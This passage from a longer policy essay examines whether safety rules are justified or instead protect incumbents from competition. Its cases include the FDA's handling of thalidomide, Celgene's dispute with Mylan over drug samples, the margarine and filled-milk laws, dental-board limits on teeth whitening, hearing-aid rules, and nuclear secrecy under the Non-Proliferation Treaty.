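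There are serious objections to this estimate. The number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, and it fell in other countries too, so the law can't be responsible for the whole gap. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas later found a steeper decline in the United States than in Britain, which suggests that the law caused part of it. Peltzman also trusted doctors to discover which drugs were useless. When the FDA reviewed 3,443 products that it had cleared before 1962, it found that 1,051 lacked adequate evidence that they worked, although doctors had been prescribing many of them for years. Counting new drugs also gives a minor variation on an existing drug as much weight as a cure.

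The risk of another thalidomide is a good argument for Kelsey's veto, but it does little to justify the amendments' extra requirement, because she already had the veto. Defenders of the amendments sometimes cite this risk, arguing that one more such disaster would outweigh all these harms. The amendments probably delayed useful drugs, but Peltzman's estimate of the harm is too uncertain to settle whether the better evidence was worth it. Individual examples can also mislead. Critics of the FDA pointed to practolol, a heart drug available to British but not American patients, until doctors found that it could damage the eyes and the lining of the abdomen. Its maker withdrew it from general use in 1975.

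### The patients who could not wait

AIDS made the harm from delay much more visible. A healthy person could wait two more years for data on a sedative, but many people with AIDS expected to be dead by then. In October 1988, members of the activist group ACT UP surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland. They wanted patients to have access to experimental drugs once early tests had shown the drugs to be reasonably safe, and an end to trials that gave dying people placebos. They also objected that trials excluded many of those most affected.

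The FDA had already begun to speed up access to drugs for serious illnesses. In 1987 it approved the first AIDS drug, AZT, after a trial in which 19 patients on placebo died, compared with one on the drug. That year it also made it easier for seriously ill people to get experimental drugs outside a trial. In 1992 it set up a "parallel track" for AIDS patients who couldn't join trials. It also introduced accelerated approval, which let a company win approval for a drug against a serious disease by showing an effect on a laboratory measure, such as the number of immune cells, that was reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company had to confirm the benefit afterwards.

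Laboratory measures can be misleading. In 1993 the European Concorde trial reported that giving AZT early to infected people without symptoms kept their immune cell counts higher but did not help them live longer. Some activists became more cautious, and in 1994 the Treatment Action Group, which had grown out of ACT UP, asked the FDA not to rush approval of a new drug without a larger trial. The activists were right that a treatment for a fatal disease shouldn't have to meet the same standard of proof as a sleeping pill, but it still needs proof that it works. Accelerated approval is a fair compromise if companies finish the later trials, which many have been slow to do.

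The same 1992 regulation also let the FDA approve a dangerous drug on condition that the company restrict its distribution. The agency first used this power to bring back thalidomide.

### Thalidomide returns under lock and key

In the 1960s, doctors abroad discovered that thalidomide relieved a painful complication of leprosy. By the 1990s, some American AIDS patients were buying it through informal clubs that imported medicines, with little protection against its use in pregnancy. In July 1998, the FDA let the American company Celgene sell it for leprosy patients under the name Thalomid. It later became a treatment for multiple myeloma, a cancer of the blood. Revlimid, a related drug that Celgene introduced in 2005, carried restrictions similar to Thalomid's.

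Celgene (2014) described the programme in its brief to the court that later heard the dispute. Only trained and certified doctors could prescribe Thalomid. They had to explain the risk, test women for pregnancy, provide contraception and report to Celgene before they received an authorisation number for the prescription. The pharmacy then needed a second code from Celgene, and could supply at most 28 days' worth. Celgene tracked every dose. The programme was much milder than the old ban, and it let patients with leprosy or cancer get a drug that helped them.

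The programme also meant that nobody could buy the drug without going through Celgene. Other firms may sell a generic copy of a drug once no valid patent or other legal barrier prevents it. They do not have to repeat all the original trials, but they must show that the copy enters the bloodstream at a similar rate and to a similar extent. For this they need samples of the original, which they normally buy from a wholesaler. Celgene had a strong commercial reason to withhold its samples, because generics sell for much less. According to the Federal Trade Commission, which intervened in the dispute, the first generic typically costs 20–30% less than the original, and the discount can reach 85% or more when others follow.

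### Mylan asks for samples

In October 2004, the generic company Mylan asked Celgene for Thalomid through an intermediary. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey's *Oral Opinion* (2014) recounts Mylan's allegations about what followed. Celgene first said it did not deal with intermediaries, then said it needed the FDA's agreement. Mylan went to the FDA, which asked for a detailed safety plan and in September 2007 found the plan "acceptable", with some additions.

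In January 2008 Celgene replied that it had concerns "independent of FDA's regulatory oversight" and asked for ten kinds of information, including Mylan's safety record and insurance. Mylan supplied material and promised to cover Celgene's liability, and the companies agreed on terms for this in April 2009. In June Celgene asked for more information about the insurance, and Mylan gave up. Mylan went through much the same process for Revlimid. In March 2014 it sent a signed liability agreement, Celgene asked for eight more kinds of information, and Mylan sued.

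Celgene had serious arguments in its defence. If a woman in Mylan's study had become pregnant while taking the drug, her child might have been born without arms or legs, and the FDA might have withdrawn Celgene's approval, which would have hurt patients who had nothing to do with Mylan. Courts in some states had held makers of original drugs liable for injuries from generic copies. A company's promise to pay for damage is worth little if it has no money or insurance, so Celgene had some reason to ask whether Mylan could pay. Celgene also said it had sold Thalomid to other generic companies that met its requirements. Mylan was responsible for some of the delay, since it applied to the FDA in January 2006 but did not submit its detailed plan until May 2007.

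The defence is weak for the period after September 2007, by which time the agency responsible for patient safety had reviewed and accepted Mylan's plan. Such a study needs only a limited quantity of the drug and can exclude women who might become pregnant (men in the study still need to take precautions, because the drug passes into semen). Celgene could reasonably also ask for insurance and an indemnity. But it requested new information each time Mylan answered, and it never published a standard that Mylan could meet. Unlike Hilti, the nail-gun maker, which had avoided the safety authorities, Celgene sent its competitor to them and then treated their answer as insufficient.

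Celgene argued that, regardless of safety, it had no duty to help its rivals, especially with patented drugs, because American law usually lets even a monopolist choose its customers. The Federal Trade Commission replied in a June 2014 brief that there are exceptions. Mylan had offered the full retail price for a product that Celgene already sold to others. If a company turns down a profitable sale because the buyer would become a competitor, it gives up money now to protect its monopoly later. This reasoning applies only if the sale is profitable, and Celgene said the price did not cover the risk. The refusal alone doesn't show which explanation is right. That depends on whether the safeguards on offer would have removed most of the risk, and the FDA's approval of Mylan's plan suggests that they would.

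The commission also qualified its support. It warned that the evidence might not bear out Mylan's claims. It had not sued anyone over such restrictions, although The Pink Sheet's *FTC Backs Mylan's REMS Antitrust Lawsuit Against Celgene* (2014) reported that it had opened an investigation of Celgene four years earlier. In December 2014 Judge Esther Salas let the monopoly claims go ahead and dismissed the claim that Celgene had conspired with its distributors. At that stage she had to assume Mylan's account was true. Saiber (2018), a law firm that acted for Mylan, reported that she later refused to decide the case for Celgene without a trial because the facts were in dispute.

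The case never went to trial because Celgene agreed in July 2019 to pay $62 million to settle it, according to Law360's *Mylan Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. Celgene Corporation*. Celgene had sold about $9.7 billion of Revlimid in 2018, so the settlement equaled less than three days' sales of the drug. The law firm Robins Kaplan thinks courts will probably reject safety as a reason for denying samples to rivals. That is plausible, but the settlement left the question undecided in this case.

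We also don't know how much the refusals raised prices. Another firm, Natco, managed to apply to sell a generic version of Revlimid in 2010, and Celgene sued it for patent infringement. Celgene had patented parts of its safety programme, and Natco conceded that it infringed some of those patents. Centene's *Complaint* (2026), a suit by a large health insurer, alleges that Celgene later settled with generic makers by giving them a share of its profits if they entered the market late and sold limited quantities. If that is true, the settlements may have done more to keep Revlimid expensive than the refusal to supply samples did.

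### Congress takes away the veto

In 2007, when Congress gave the FDA general power to require safety programmes for dangerous drugs, it also forbade companies to use them to "block or delay approval" of generics. But the law did not require companies to sell samples to generic manufacturers, and the FDA could only tell Celgene that it was allowed to sell them.

The CREATES Act, which became law in December 2019, lets a generic maker sue the original drug's seller for not providing enough samples, on commercially reasonable terms, within 31 days of a request. If the drug is under restricted distribution, the generic maker must first get the FDA's authorisation by showing that it will protect the people in its study about as well as the safety programme would. The FDA has 120 days to answer. If the seller still refuses without a legitimate business reason, a court can order the sale and impose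 a payment of up to the seller's revenue from the drug during the delay.

The Act also shields the seller from liability if the generic maker fails to take adequate precautions during testing. This addresses one of Celgene's more reasonable concerns. It also makes pretext easier to spot, because a company worried about being sued for a rival's mistakes should now be much more willing to sell, while one that wanted to keep rivals out still has the same reason to stall.

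The old law generally required generic makers to share one safety programme with the original maker, which gave the original maker another opportunity to delay. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 965, the CREATES Act of 2019* (2019) explains that the bill also gave the FDA more freedom to let generic makers run comparable programmes of their own.

The office estimated that the House version would reduce the federal deficit by $3.9 billion between 2019 and 2029, by cutting spending by $3.3 billion and raising revenue by $0.6 billion. *Reforms would save taxpayers $3.7B. by removing obstacles to lower-cost prescription drugs*, from Senator Grassley's office, put the figure at $3.7 billion when the measure joined the year-end spending agreement. These sums are substantial but small compared with the $217 billion that generics saved Americans in 2012 alone, according to an industry estimate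 cited by the Federal Trade Commission. The federal figures leave out savings to private insurers and patients, but they still suggest that refusals to sell samples were a serious obstacle for a limited number of drugs and did not hold back generics in general.

It is unclear whether the Act has produced these savings. The FDA issued draft guidance in 2022 on how to apply for authorisation, and only a few lawsuits under the Act have become public. Companies may now sell samples because they would lose in court, as Congress intended. Or generic makers may still face patents and settlements after getting samples, and so not think the samples are worth suing over. Most sales of samples are private, so we can't infer much from the number of lawsuits. Generic versions of Revlimid reached American patients in 2022, but under patent settlements, so little of this can be credited to the Act.

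### The two refusals compared

The table shows how the six tests apply to Kelsey's refusal and to Celgene's handling of Mylan's requests. It leaves out Celgene's patient safeguards, which Mylan never asked a court to remove.

| Test | Kelsey, 1960–62 | Celgene, 2004–14 |
|---|---|---|
| Shown hazard | Nerve damage shown, harm to the fetus only suspected | Harm to the fetus beyond dispute |
| Real reduction of it | Large: 17 American cases, over 2,500 German ones | Probably small once the FDA had accepted Mylan's plan |
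| No milder measure that would do | No established power to approve a drug with restricted distribution | Supervised sale of a limited quantity |
| Equal rules for holder and rivals | Every applicant had to show safety | Disputed: Celgene supplied researchers and some generic makers |
| Public reasons with a right of challenge | Merrell received reasons and could answer them | Reasons changed, and Mylan could challenge them only by suing |
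| End date or review | New data reopened the question | No deadline |

Celgene does better than Kelsey on the first test and worse on nearly all the others, which is a reason not to judge a restriction by how frightening the hazard is. Thalidomide's dangers were well known by 2004, but that knowledge made it possible to design a safe study, and the FDA had spent years learning how to supervise one. Kelsey could only let Merrell sell the drug to pregnant women across the country or make the company wait.

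Kelsey and Celgene also had different interests in the outcome. Kelsey had nothing to sell, and if she was too cautious, it was for the reasons Peltzman and the AIDS activists complained about. Celgene would lose money once it accepted a competitor's safety plan. Its worries may still have been sincere, but this is a good reason to let someone else decide when the plan is good enough. Mylan's allegation about equal rules is harder to assess. Mylan said that Celgene had supplied research organisations outside the restricted network while refusing to supply a competitor, whereas Celgene said that its clinical studies followed the same safety rules as ordinary treatment. A trial could have settled this by comparing what Celgene required of the researchers with what it required of Mylan.

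## When did public-health rules keep rivals out of a market?

Celgene used a patient-safety programme beyond its purpose to delay Mylan, and risked a lawsuit by doing so. A business is much more secure when the health rule itself excludes its competitors. American lawmakers and regulators have reserved slaughtering for one company, protected butter from cheaper fats, and allowed only professionals to whiten teeth or supply hearing aids. They gave health reasons each time, some of them good.

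### One slaughterhouse for New Orleans

New Orleans in the 1860s had no public sewers. Dealers drove cattle through the streets to the butchers, who threw the waste into the streets or the Mississippi, according to 64 Parishes' *Slaughterhouse Case*. Lurie (2005), in *Reflections on Justice Samuel F. Miller and the Slaughter-House Cases*, counts at least 36 yellow fever epidemics in the city between 1796 and 1869, and at least 11 cholera epidemics between 1832 and 1869. The city had tried to move the slaughterhouses out as early as 1804, but the butchers became a strong political bloc and officials kept backing down. Mosquitoes carry yellow fever and cholera spreads mainly through human waste, so the slaughterhouses caused less of this disease than people thought at the time, but rotting offal in the streets and the river was still a good reason to act.

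In March 1869 Louisiana's legislature gave a new company of seventeen named people the sole right to land and slaughter animals in three parishes for 25 years. All other slaughterhouses there had to close. Under the statute, which the Supreme Court's *Slaughter-House Cases* (1873) reprints, the company had to build a slaughterhouse outside the crowded part of New Orleans, large enough for 500 animals a day, and faced a $250 fine if it refused an animal that a state inspector had passed. It could charge butchers a dollar for each head of cattle and 50 cents for a hog or calf, and it kept the head, feet and entrails of every animal except hogs.

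The butchers sued and lost, five to four. The majority reasoned that they could still slaughter animals and sell their own meat, and only had to slaughter in a particular place and pay to use it. The majority added that nobody would have objected if the legislature had given the same privileges to the city government, and that the butchers would have been in the same position. The butchers' position would have been the same, but the profits would have gone to the city, which could have spent them on sewers.

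Justice Stephen Field, who dissented, called the health argument for the exclusive grant "a shallow one". He found only two provisions in the statute that protected health. One moved the slaughtering below the city, and the other required the inspection of animals. He argued that if one company could safely slaughter animals across a district of more than a thousand square miles, so could anyone else who followed the same two rules.

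Field was right about the two provisions, but he didn't address how the new building would be financed. Investors might not have paid for it if butchers could keep using their own sheds. Lurie points out that Field accepted this sort of reasoning in a later case about a telegraph company, where he wrote that an exclusive privilege is often the only inducement for a risky undertaking. A central building also made inspection easier in a city that had failed to enforce sanitary rules for decades. These reasons justify some period of protection, though the state could have given the franchise to the bidder who would accept the lowest fees or the shortest term.

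The company's founders probably cared more about money than health. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Slaughterhouse Cases* (2006) notes that hardly any of them had worked with livestock, and that people in New Orleans expected the trade in Texas cattle to become very profitable. It also finds ample evidence that the reform was overdue, and other cities had already centralized slaughtering. The butchers alleged that the founders had bribed legislators. The company's lawyer challenged them to name one, and the butchers' lawyer later played down the accusation. As with Yandle's bootleggers, the founders' motives are weak evidence of whether the city needed the law.

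The company had to admit every butcher at a fixed price, so it collected an income from the trade but could not decide who practised it. It therefore had much less control than AT&T had over telephone attachments.

In 1879 Louisiana adopted a new constitution that abolished the monopoly but still required a health board to approve slaughtering sites. The company argued that the state had broken a 25-year contract. In *Butchers' Union Co. v. Crescent City Co.* (1884), the Supreme Court ruled against the company because a legislature cannot bargain away its power to protect public health. Louisiana had kept the health rule and dropped the franchise, as Field wanted. This doesn't prove that the franchise was unnecessary in 1869, because by 1879 the company had already built its slaughterhouse.

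### Butter against its substitutes

Margarine was cheaper than butter, and American dairy farmers began to worry about it after an inventor patented the manufacturing process in 1873. Strong's *A Post-Script to Carolene Products* recounts that Pennsylvania banned the manufacture and sale of margarine in 1885. The next year Congress taxed it at two cents a pound and charged annual fees to everyone who made or sold it. In 1902 Congress raised the tax to ten cents for margarine coloured yellow and cut it to a quarter of a cent for the rest. Many states banned the colouring.

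The margarine laws addressed a real problem, because grocers sold margarine as butter. But the yellow dye was harmless, and butter makers used it themselves because butter is pale in winter. Clear labels and penalties for fraud would have protected customers without making margarine expensive or unattractive. Congress kept the federal tax until 1950. Scientists later found that the hardened vegetable oils in many margarines raised the risk of heart disease, but this can't justify the old laws, which mostly depended on colour.

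The health argument was stronger for filled milk, which is skimmed milk with vegetable oil in place of the butterfat. Congress banned it from interstate trade in 1923. The Carolene Products Company made a version called Milnut from condensed skimmed milk and coconut oil. According to the National Constitution Center's summary, the company argued that the law was meant to protect established milk producers.

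The Supreme Court's *United States v. Carolene Products Co* (1938) upheld the ban on filled milk. Butterfat is rich in vitamin A and coconut oil has none, and two committees of Congress had concluded that children who drank filled milk instead of ordinary milk became undernourished. The committees also reported that labels did not help customers who could not read them or who were served the product in a boarding house. Milnut, the filled milk in the case, was safe to drink, as SCOTUSblog observes, but that does not address the concern that a child who drank little else would be undernourished.

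Geoffrey Miller, in *The True Story of Carolene Products* (1997, first published in 1987), treats the ban as special-interest legislation and its health justification as bogus. I wouldn't go that far about the vitamins, but the wording of the law supports much of his case. Skimmed milk, which also lacks butterfat, stayed legal as long as nobody added oil to it. The law also exempted certain infant foods if they were clearly labeled and did not taste like milk, so Congress was willing to rely on a label for the children it was most worried about. If a poor family's alternative to filled milk was skimmed milk or no milk, the ban didn't improve its children's diet.

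The judges did not test the law in this way. They held that Congress may act against one evil and leave a similar one alone, and that whether labels were enough was for Congress to decide. It was enough that the need for a ban was "at least debatable". But they added that a company could challenge such a law by showing that the facts behind it no longer existed.

Carolene soon tried something like this by adding vitamins A and D to its product, which removed the main health objection. But in 1944 the Supreme Court upheld a new conviction because customers might still mistake filled milk for real milk. A federal court in Illinois struck the law down in 1972, noting that companies could legally ship imitation milk that was at least as easy to confuse with milk. The ban had lasted 49 years, nearly thirty of them after the vitamin problem could be solved. Miller notes that supermarkets now sell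 filled milk openly.

### Dentists and teeth whitening

The dairy industry had to persuade Congress, but North Carolina's dentists could act through the state's dental board. Six of its eight members had to be practising dentists, elected by other dentists. From about 2003, salons and mall kiosks began to offer teeth whitening for less than dentists charged. Dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices and seldom about injuries. Beginning in 2006, the board sent at least 47 letters ordering people to stop, and in many of them it warned that practising dentistry without a licence is a crime. It also wrote to the owners of shopping malls, and the kiosks closed.

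State law did not mention teeth whitening, but it allowed only dentists to remove stains from teeth. The board could have asked a court whether this rule covered the kiosks, but it relied on its own letters instead. The Federal Trade Commission sued, and rejected the board's safety argument after finding considerable evidence that whitening by non-dentists was safe. Meanwhile, drugstores kept selling whitening strips that used the same kind of chemical.

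In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against the board. A state may restrict competition, and its own agencies are usually immune from antitrust law when they do so. But a board controlled by people who work in the occupation it regulates is immune only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must review the substance of the board's decisions, have the power to veto or change them, and not compete in the same market. The court did not decide whether teeth-whitening kiosks were safe.

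Justice Samuel Alito objected in dissent that states had put practitioners on medical and dental boards for more than a century, and that an industry can also capture officials who don't belong to it. Both points are fair. Dentists can also tell, as a supervisor in the state capital can't, when a dark tooth is dead or decayed and needs treatment instead of bleach. Strong peroxide gel can burn the gums. Because of such risks, the European Union requires a dentist, or someone under a dentist's supervision, to carry out the first treatment with stronger whitening products. This rule still reserves business for dentists, but legislators adopted it in public and tied it to a stated concentration of peroxide. North Carolina's dentists, by contrast, were ruling on their own competitors, and they did so through letters that threatened prosecution.

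### HIV tests and hearing aids at home

The FDA sold no HIV tests, so it had no sales of its own to protect when it resisted home testing for years. In the late 1980s it would consider blood-collection kits only for professional use. Officials worried that people would spoil their samples or misread the results, and that someone who learnt of an infection alone might commit suicide. Little effective treatment existed then, so a positive result was close to a death sentence and early diagnosis helped less than it does now.

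In 1996 the FDA approved HIV test kits that let people prick a finger at home, mail the dried blood to a laboratory and phone for the result, with a counsellor available on the line. Providing counselling was a milder measure than a ban, and it addressed the fear of people learning the news alone. In 2012 the agency approved OraQuick, which gives a result at home in about twenty minutes from a gum swab.

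The concern about accuracy was justified. In a trial with untrained users, OraQuick missed about one infection in twelve, far more than when professionals used it. FDA staff estimated that in its first year the test might reveal 45,000 undiagnosed infections and wrongly reassure about 3,800 infected people. It sold much less than they had assumed, partly because it cost about $40.

Evidence has given less support to the fear of suicide. *A Review of the Evidence of Harm from Self-Tests* (Brown, Djimeu and Cameron, 2014) found very little sign of harm, although few studies had looked for it carefully. The evidence of benefit is stronger. In *Effect of Internet-Distributed HIV Self-tests on HIV Diagnosis and Behavioral Outcomes in Men Who Have Sex With Men*, MacGowan and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 2,665 men to receive free self-tests by post or to a control group. Over a year, 25 men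 in the first group and 11 in the second reported a new diagnosis. Because the groups were assigned at random, the self-tests probably detected infections that would otherwise have gone unnoticed for longer.

The people who sold hearing aids did have a stake in the restriction. From 1977, federal rules required a medical examination before buying a hearing aid, though adults could sign a waiver. State laws generally allowed only licensed sellers to sell them. A pair cost about $4,700 on average in 2013, including fitting. The National Academies' *Hearing Health Care for Adults* (2016) found no evidence that the examination or the waiver brought adults a meaningful health benefit. In 2017, Congress told the FDA to create an over-the-counter category for adults with mild to moderate hearing loss, and these aids went on sale in October 2022.

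While the FDA was writing the rule, associations of audiologists and hearing-aid sellers asked for a low limit on amplification. This would have made the new aids too weak for many people with moderate hearing loss, and the FDA refused. But the agency accepted their valid point that an aid that is too loud can damage hearing, and after public comments it lowered its proposed maximum output from 115 to 111 decibels for most devices.

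Over-the-counter aids now cost from a few hundred dollars to about $3,000 a pair. In 2024 the FDA authorised software that turns Apple's $249 earphones into a hearing aid. Cheaper options exist, but early uptake was low. In a 2023 survey for the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association, which represents audiologists, only about 2% of people over 40 with hearing difficulties had bought an over-the-counter aid. Many people with mild loss don't think they need a hearing aid at any price, so the old rules were probably not the main reason they went without.

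Professional fitting is still useful. Humes and colleagues (2017), in *The Effects of Service-Delivery Model and Purchase Price on Hearing-Aid Outcomes in Older Adults*, gave the same hearing aids to people who chose their own settings and to people who saw an audiologist. Both groups heard about equally well, but 81% of the audiologists' patients wanted to keep their aids, compared with 55% of those who chose their own settings. These results support offering the service but do little to justify making everyone pay for it. The harm from skipping a professional is harder to measure, because a buyer may never learn that a treatable disease caused the hearing loss.

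### Signs that recur

Three signs that a rule protects existing sellers from competition appear in these cases: there is little evidence of a hazard, the rule names a seller instead of setting a standard that any seller could meet, and competitors decide who may enter the market.

| Case | Evidence for the health claim | What the rule reserved or banned | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slaughterhouses | Good for moving and inspecting the trade | All slaughtering, for one company | Legislature |
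| Margarine | Fraud was common, but the dye was harmless | Yellow colour, by tax or ban | Congress and states |
| Filled milk | Good until makers added vitamins | Skimmed milk with added oil | Congress |
| Teeth whitening | Few reports of injury | The service, for dentists | A board of mostly dentists |
| Home HIV tests | Good on errors, weak on suicide | Testing, for professionals | FDA |
| Hearing aids before 2022 | Weak for the required examination | Sales, for licensed sellers | FDA and states |

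Thin evidence is the least reliable of the three. Officials often have to act before the evidence is good, as Kelsey did with thalidomide. New Orleans had plenty of evidence but still gave one company a privilege that health did not obviously require. It is more useful to ask, as Field did, whose health would suffer if only the part of the rule that excludes competitors were removed. For filled milk after 1944, requiring added vitamins and a label on the can would have protected children about as well as the ban.

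A rule that names a seller is a stronger sign of keeping rivals out than a standard is, because anyone who meets a standard can compete. Where a single seller is unavoidable, lawmakers can still fix the price and require the seller to serve everyone, as Louisiana did. A rule can also favour a group without naming it. The margarine laws never mentioned dairy farmers, but they restricted margarine makers' use of a colour that butter makers could still use.

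I worry most about competitors who decide whether a newcomer can enter the market, because they can reject it without persuading anyone else that it is dangerous. But excluding them from the process would waste their knowledge. The hearing-aid rule is a better model because the sellers gave evidence to an agency that did not share in their profits.

Because of the rule on home HIV tests, people who would not go to a clinic lost a way to learn that they were infected. None of the three signs would have identified the whole problem, since the evidence on errors was real, the rule named no company, and the officials had no product to protect.

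## What did nuclear secrecy delay, and who kept the technology?

After 1945, the United States tried to keep nuclear weapons technology from every other government, including Britain, which had helped develop it. The danger was clear after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but people still dispute whether secrecy and export controls stopped the bomb from spreading, and whether the states that already had it were entitled to keep it.

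A state that wants a nuclear weapon needs a workable design and enough fissile material, which is uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that can sustain such a reaction, and an enrichment plant raises that share. Plutonium forms inside a reactor, and a reprocessing plant separates it chemically from the used fuel. Governments have tried to withhold both the knowledge and the material, with different results.

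### Secret from the start

The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or generating power from it, except what a new Atomic Energy Commission decided was safe to publish. Most government information becomes secret only when an official decides it should be, but under this Act an idea in these fields was secret as soon as someone had it. Anyone who disclosed restricted data with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

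Within the country, the Act guarded against private monopoly, and it was drafted more carefully than Louisiana's slaughterhouse law. The Commission owned all the fissile material and nearly all the plants that made it, but it had to issue non-exclusive, fixed-term civilian licences and refuse or limit any licence that might foster a monopoly. It also had to supply researchers with fissile material, in amounts too small for a bomb.

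The Act forbade any exchange of information with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. This cut off Britain, which had pooled its work with the Americans under the Quebec Agreement of 1943. Brown notes in *U.S.-UK Nuclear Cooperation After 50 Years* that the agreement did not survive the end of the war.

The Americans had a safety argument for this rule. They said that a nuclear plant in Britain would be insecure, and in 1946 a spy scandal in Canada had exposed a British atomic scientist as a Soviet agent. But *What's the Context?* (UK Government, 2022) also reports that the Truman administration hoped to use its monopoly as leverage with the Soviet Union, and did not think a British bomb was in American interests. The safety argument and the wish for control both supported the rule, so we cannot tell from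 the rule itself which mattered more.

The American ban on sharing nuclear information did not stop Britain from building a bomb. British scientists had learned much of what they needed on the wartime project, although the Americans had kept them out of the plutonium factories. In January 1947 a small group of ministers secretly decided to build a bomb, and Britain tested one in 1952. The ban may even have encouraged the ministers, since they could not count on American protection. But they also wanted independence and prestige, so cooperation might not have satisfied them. Congress allowed a little sharing in 1951 and reopened weapons cooperation in 1958 with allies that had already made substantial progress. By then Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb and had less need of American help.

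### Four years of monopoly

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, about four years before the date American intelligence analysts had thought most likely, mid-1953. Spying was part of the reason. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked at Los Alamos with the British team, gave Moscow a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, which Soviet designers copied. The 1946 Act came too late to prevent this leak, which was the worst, and cutting off Britain afterwards could not undo it.

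The historian David Holloway has estimated that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one. If he is right, even perfect secrecy would have extended the American monopoly by only two or three years. That delay might still have been worthwhile, but it is much shorter than many Americans expected.

Getting uranium was arguably harder for Soviet engineers than designing the bomb. The Soviet Union had little uranium in 1945, and the United States and Britain had been trying to buy up the world's best ore since 1944. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years to build a bomb. But Soviet teams seized uranium in Germany and then mined poorer ore in Eastern Europe and Central Asia. Their first plutonium production reactor started in 1948, and they tested a bomb once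 it had made enough plutonium. The supply of material therefore did much to determine when they could test, but the attempt to corner the ore failed because uranium is fairly common and Stalin would accept almost any expense or hardship to mine it.

### An offer to give up the bomb last

The United States also proposed to hand the technology to an international body. Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the country at the United Nations, presented the plan in June 1946. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb, from uranium mines onwards, and would license and inspect other atomic activities. This would simplify inspection, because anyone else running an enrichment plant would be breaking the rules, and inspectors wouldn't have to work out what the plant was for.

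Baruch based his plan on an American report that, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, relied on openness and cooperation between the two powers rather than on immediate penalties. He added swift punishment for violators, which no country could veto.

The Baruch Plan was to take effect in stages. Other countries would have to reveal their uranium deposits early on, but the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only when the whole system was working. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, called the plan a device for maintaining the American monopoly, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on documents from Stalin's archive. The Soviet delegation wanted a ban on the weapons first. It also refused to give up its veto because most of the states on the UN's atomic commission sided with Washington.

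Molotov had a point, because the plan set no date for American disarmament and let the United States keep its bombs while it judged whether the controls were good enough. Baruch answered that no country will give up a winning weapon in exchange for words. This was also reasonable. If the United States had destroyed its bombs first and the inspections had then failed, it would have had neither bombs nor working controls. The Soviet alternative was weak on inspection, as one of the delegation's own scientific advisers complained, and Molotov added permanent inspection bodies only later that year.

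A fairer plan would probably have failed too, though the Soviet objection to Baruch's plan could still be sound. Stalin had started a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. Andrei Gromyko, who negotiated for the Soviet Union, later said he was certain that Stalin would not have given it up. In December 1946 the UN commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council blocked the plan.

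### The treaty's bargain

By 1964, Britain, France and China had also tested bombs. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, recognises as nuclear-weapon states those that exploded a device before 1967: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and they let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. In return they have a right to civilian nuclear technology, and all members agree to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

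The treaty fails the test of equal rules. The five recognised states got their position by testing early, not by showing that they could be trusted, and they are exempt from inspections that the other members must accept. Yet the treaty has 191 members, according to Việt Nam News' *11th NPT Review Conference under Việt Nam's presidency concludes* (2026). A country without the bomb has a reason to join even if it doesn't admire the five, because it is usually safer if its neighbours don't have the bomb either. Likewise, the public under rule A in the earlier example gains from the restriction even though the holder gains as well.

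India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. In 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Seven supplier states began meeting in London the following year and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. They agreed to sell certain equipment only under inspection and to be especially careful with enrichment and reprocessing. Since 1992 they have generally required a customer without recognised weapon status to put all its nuclear activities under inspection.

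Developing countries complained that a group of supplier countries was rewriting the treaty's promise of civilian technology. The complaint has some force, because the group's members write its rules and some of them compete to sell reactors. But the Indian test had shown that a customer's promise of peaceful use wasn't enough. In 2008, the group exempted India at Washington's urging, although India still had weapons and kept its military plants closed to inspectors. Supporters pointed to India's good record on exports and its agreement to let inspectors into more civilian reactors. Still, other countries had given up the bomb in return for this kind of trade, and they could fairly question what they had gained by doing so.

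### Was the promise to disarm kept?

The number of nuclear warheads in the world fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to an estimated 12,187 in January 2026, but no recognised weapon state has given up its arsenal. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that counts warheads, expects the total to start rising again as dismantling slows and deployment speeds up (*Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks*, 2026). New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026.

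The treaty has a review, which is one of the six tests, but its members have weakened it. In 1995 they could have let the treaty lapse after 25 years, but they extended it indefinitely and so gave up their best means of pressing the five nuclear-weapon states. They still meet every few years. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that in May 2026 they failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final document.

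The failures of the 2015, 2022 and 2026 NPT review conferences are weak evidence for campaigners' claim that the nuclear-armed states frustrate disarmament. According to Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, each conference deadlocked over a single regional issue. In 2015 it was a proposed zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East, in 2022 a Ukrainian power station under Russian occupation, and in 2026 a sentence saying that Iran may never develop nuclear weapons. The drafts are better evidence for the claim. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that negotiators had already dropped a direct call for the United States and Russia to begin talks on a successor to New START, so even an agreed document would have required little of the two countries with the largest arsenals.

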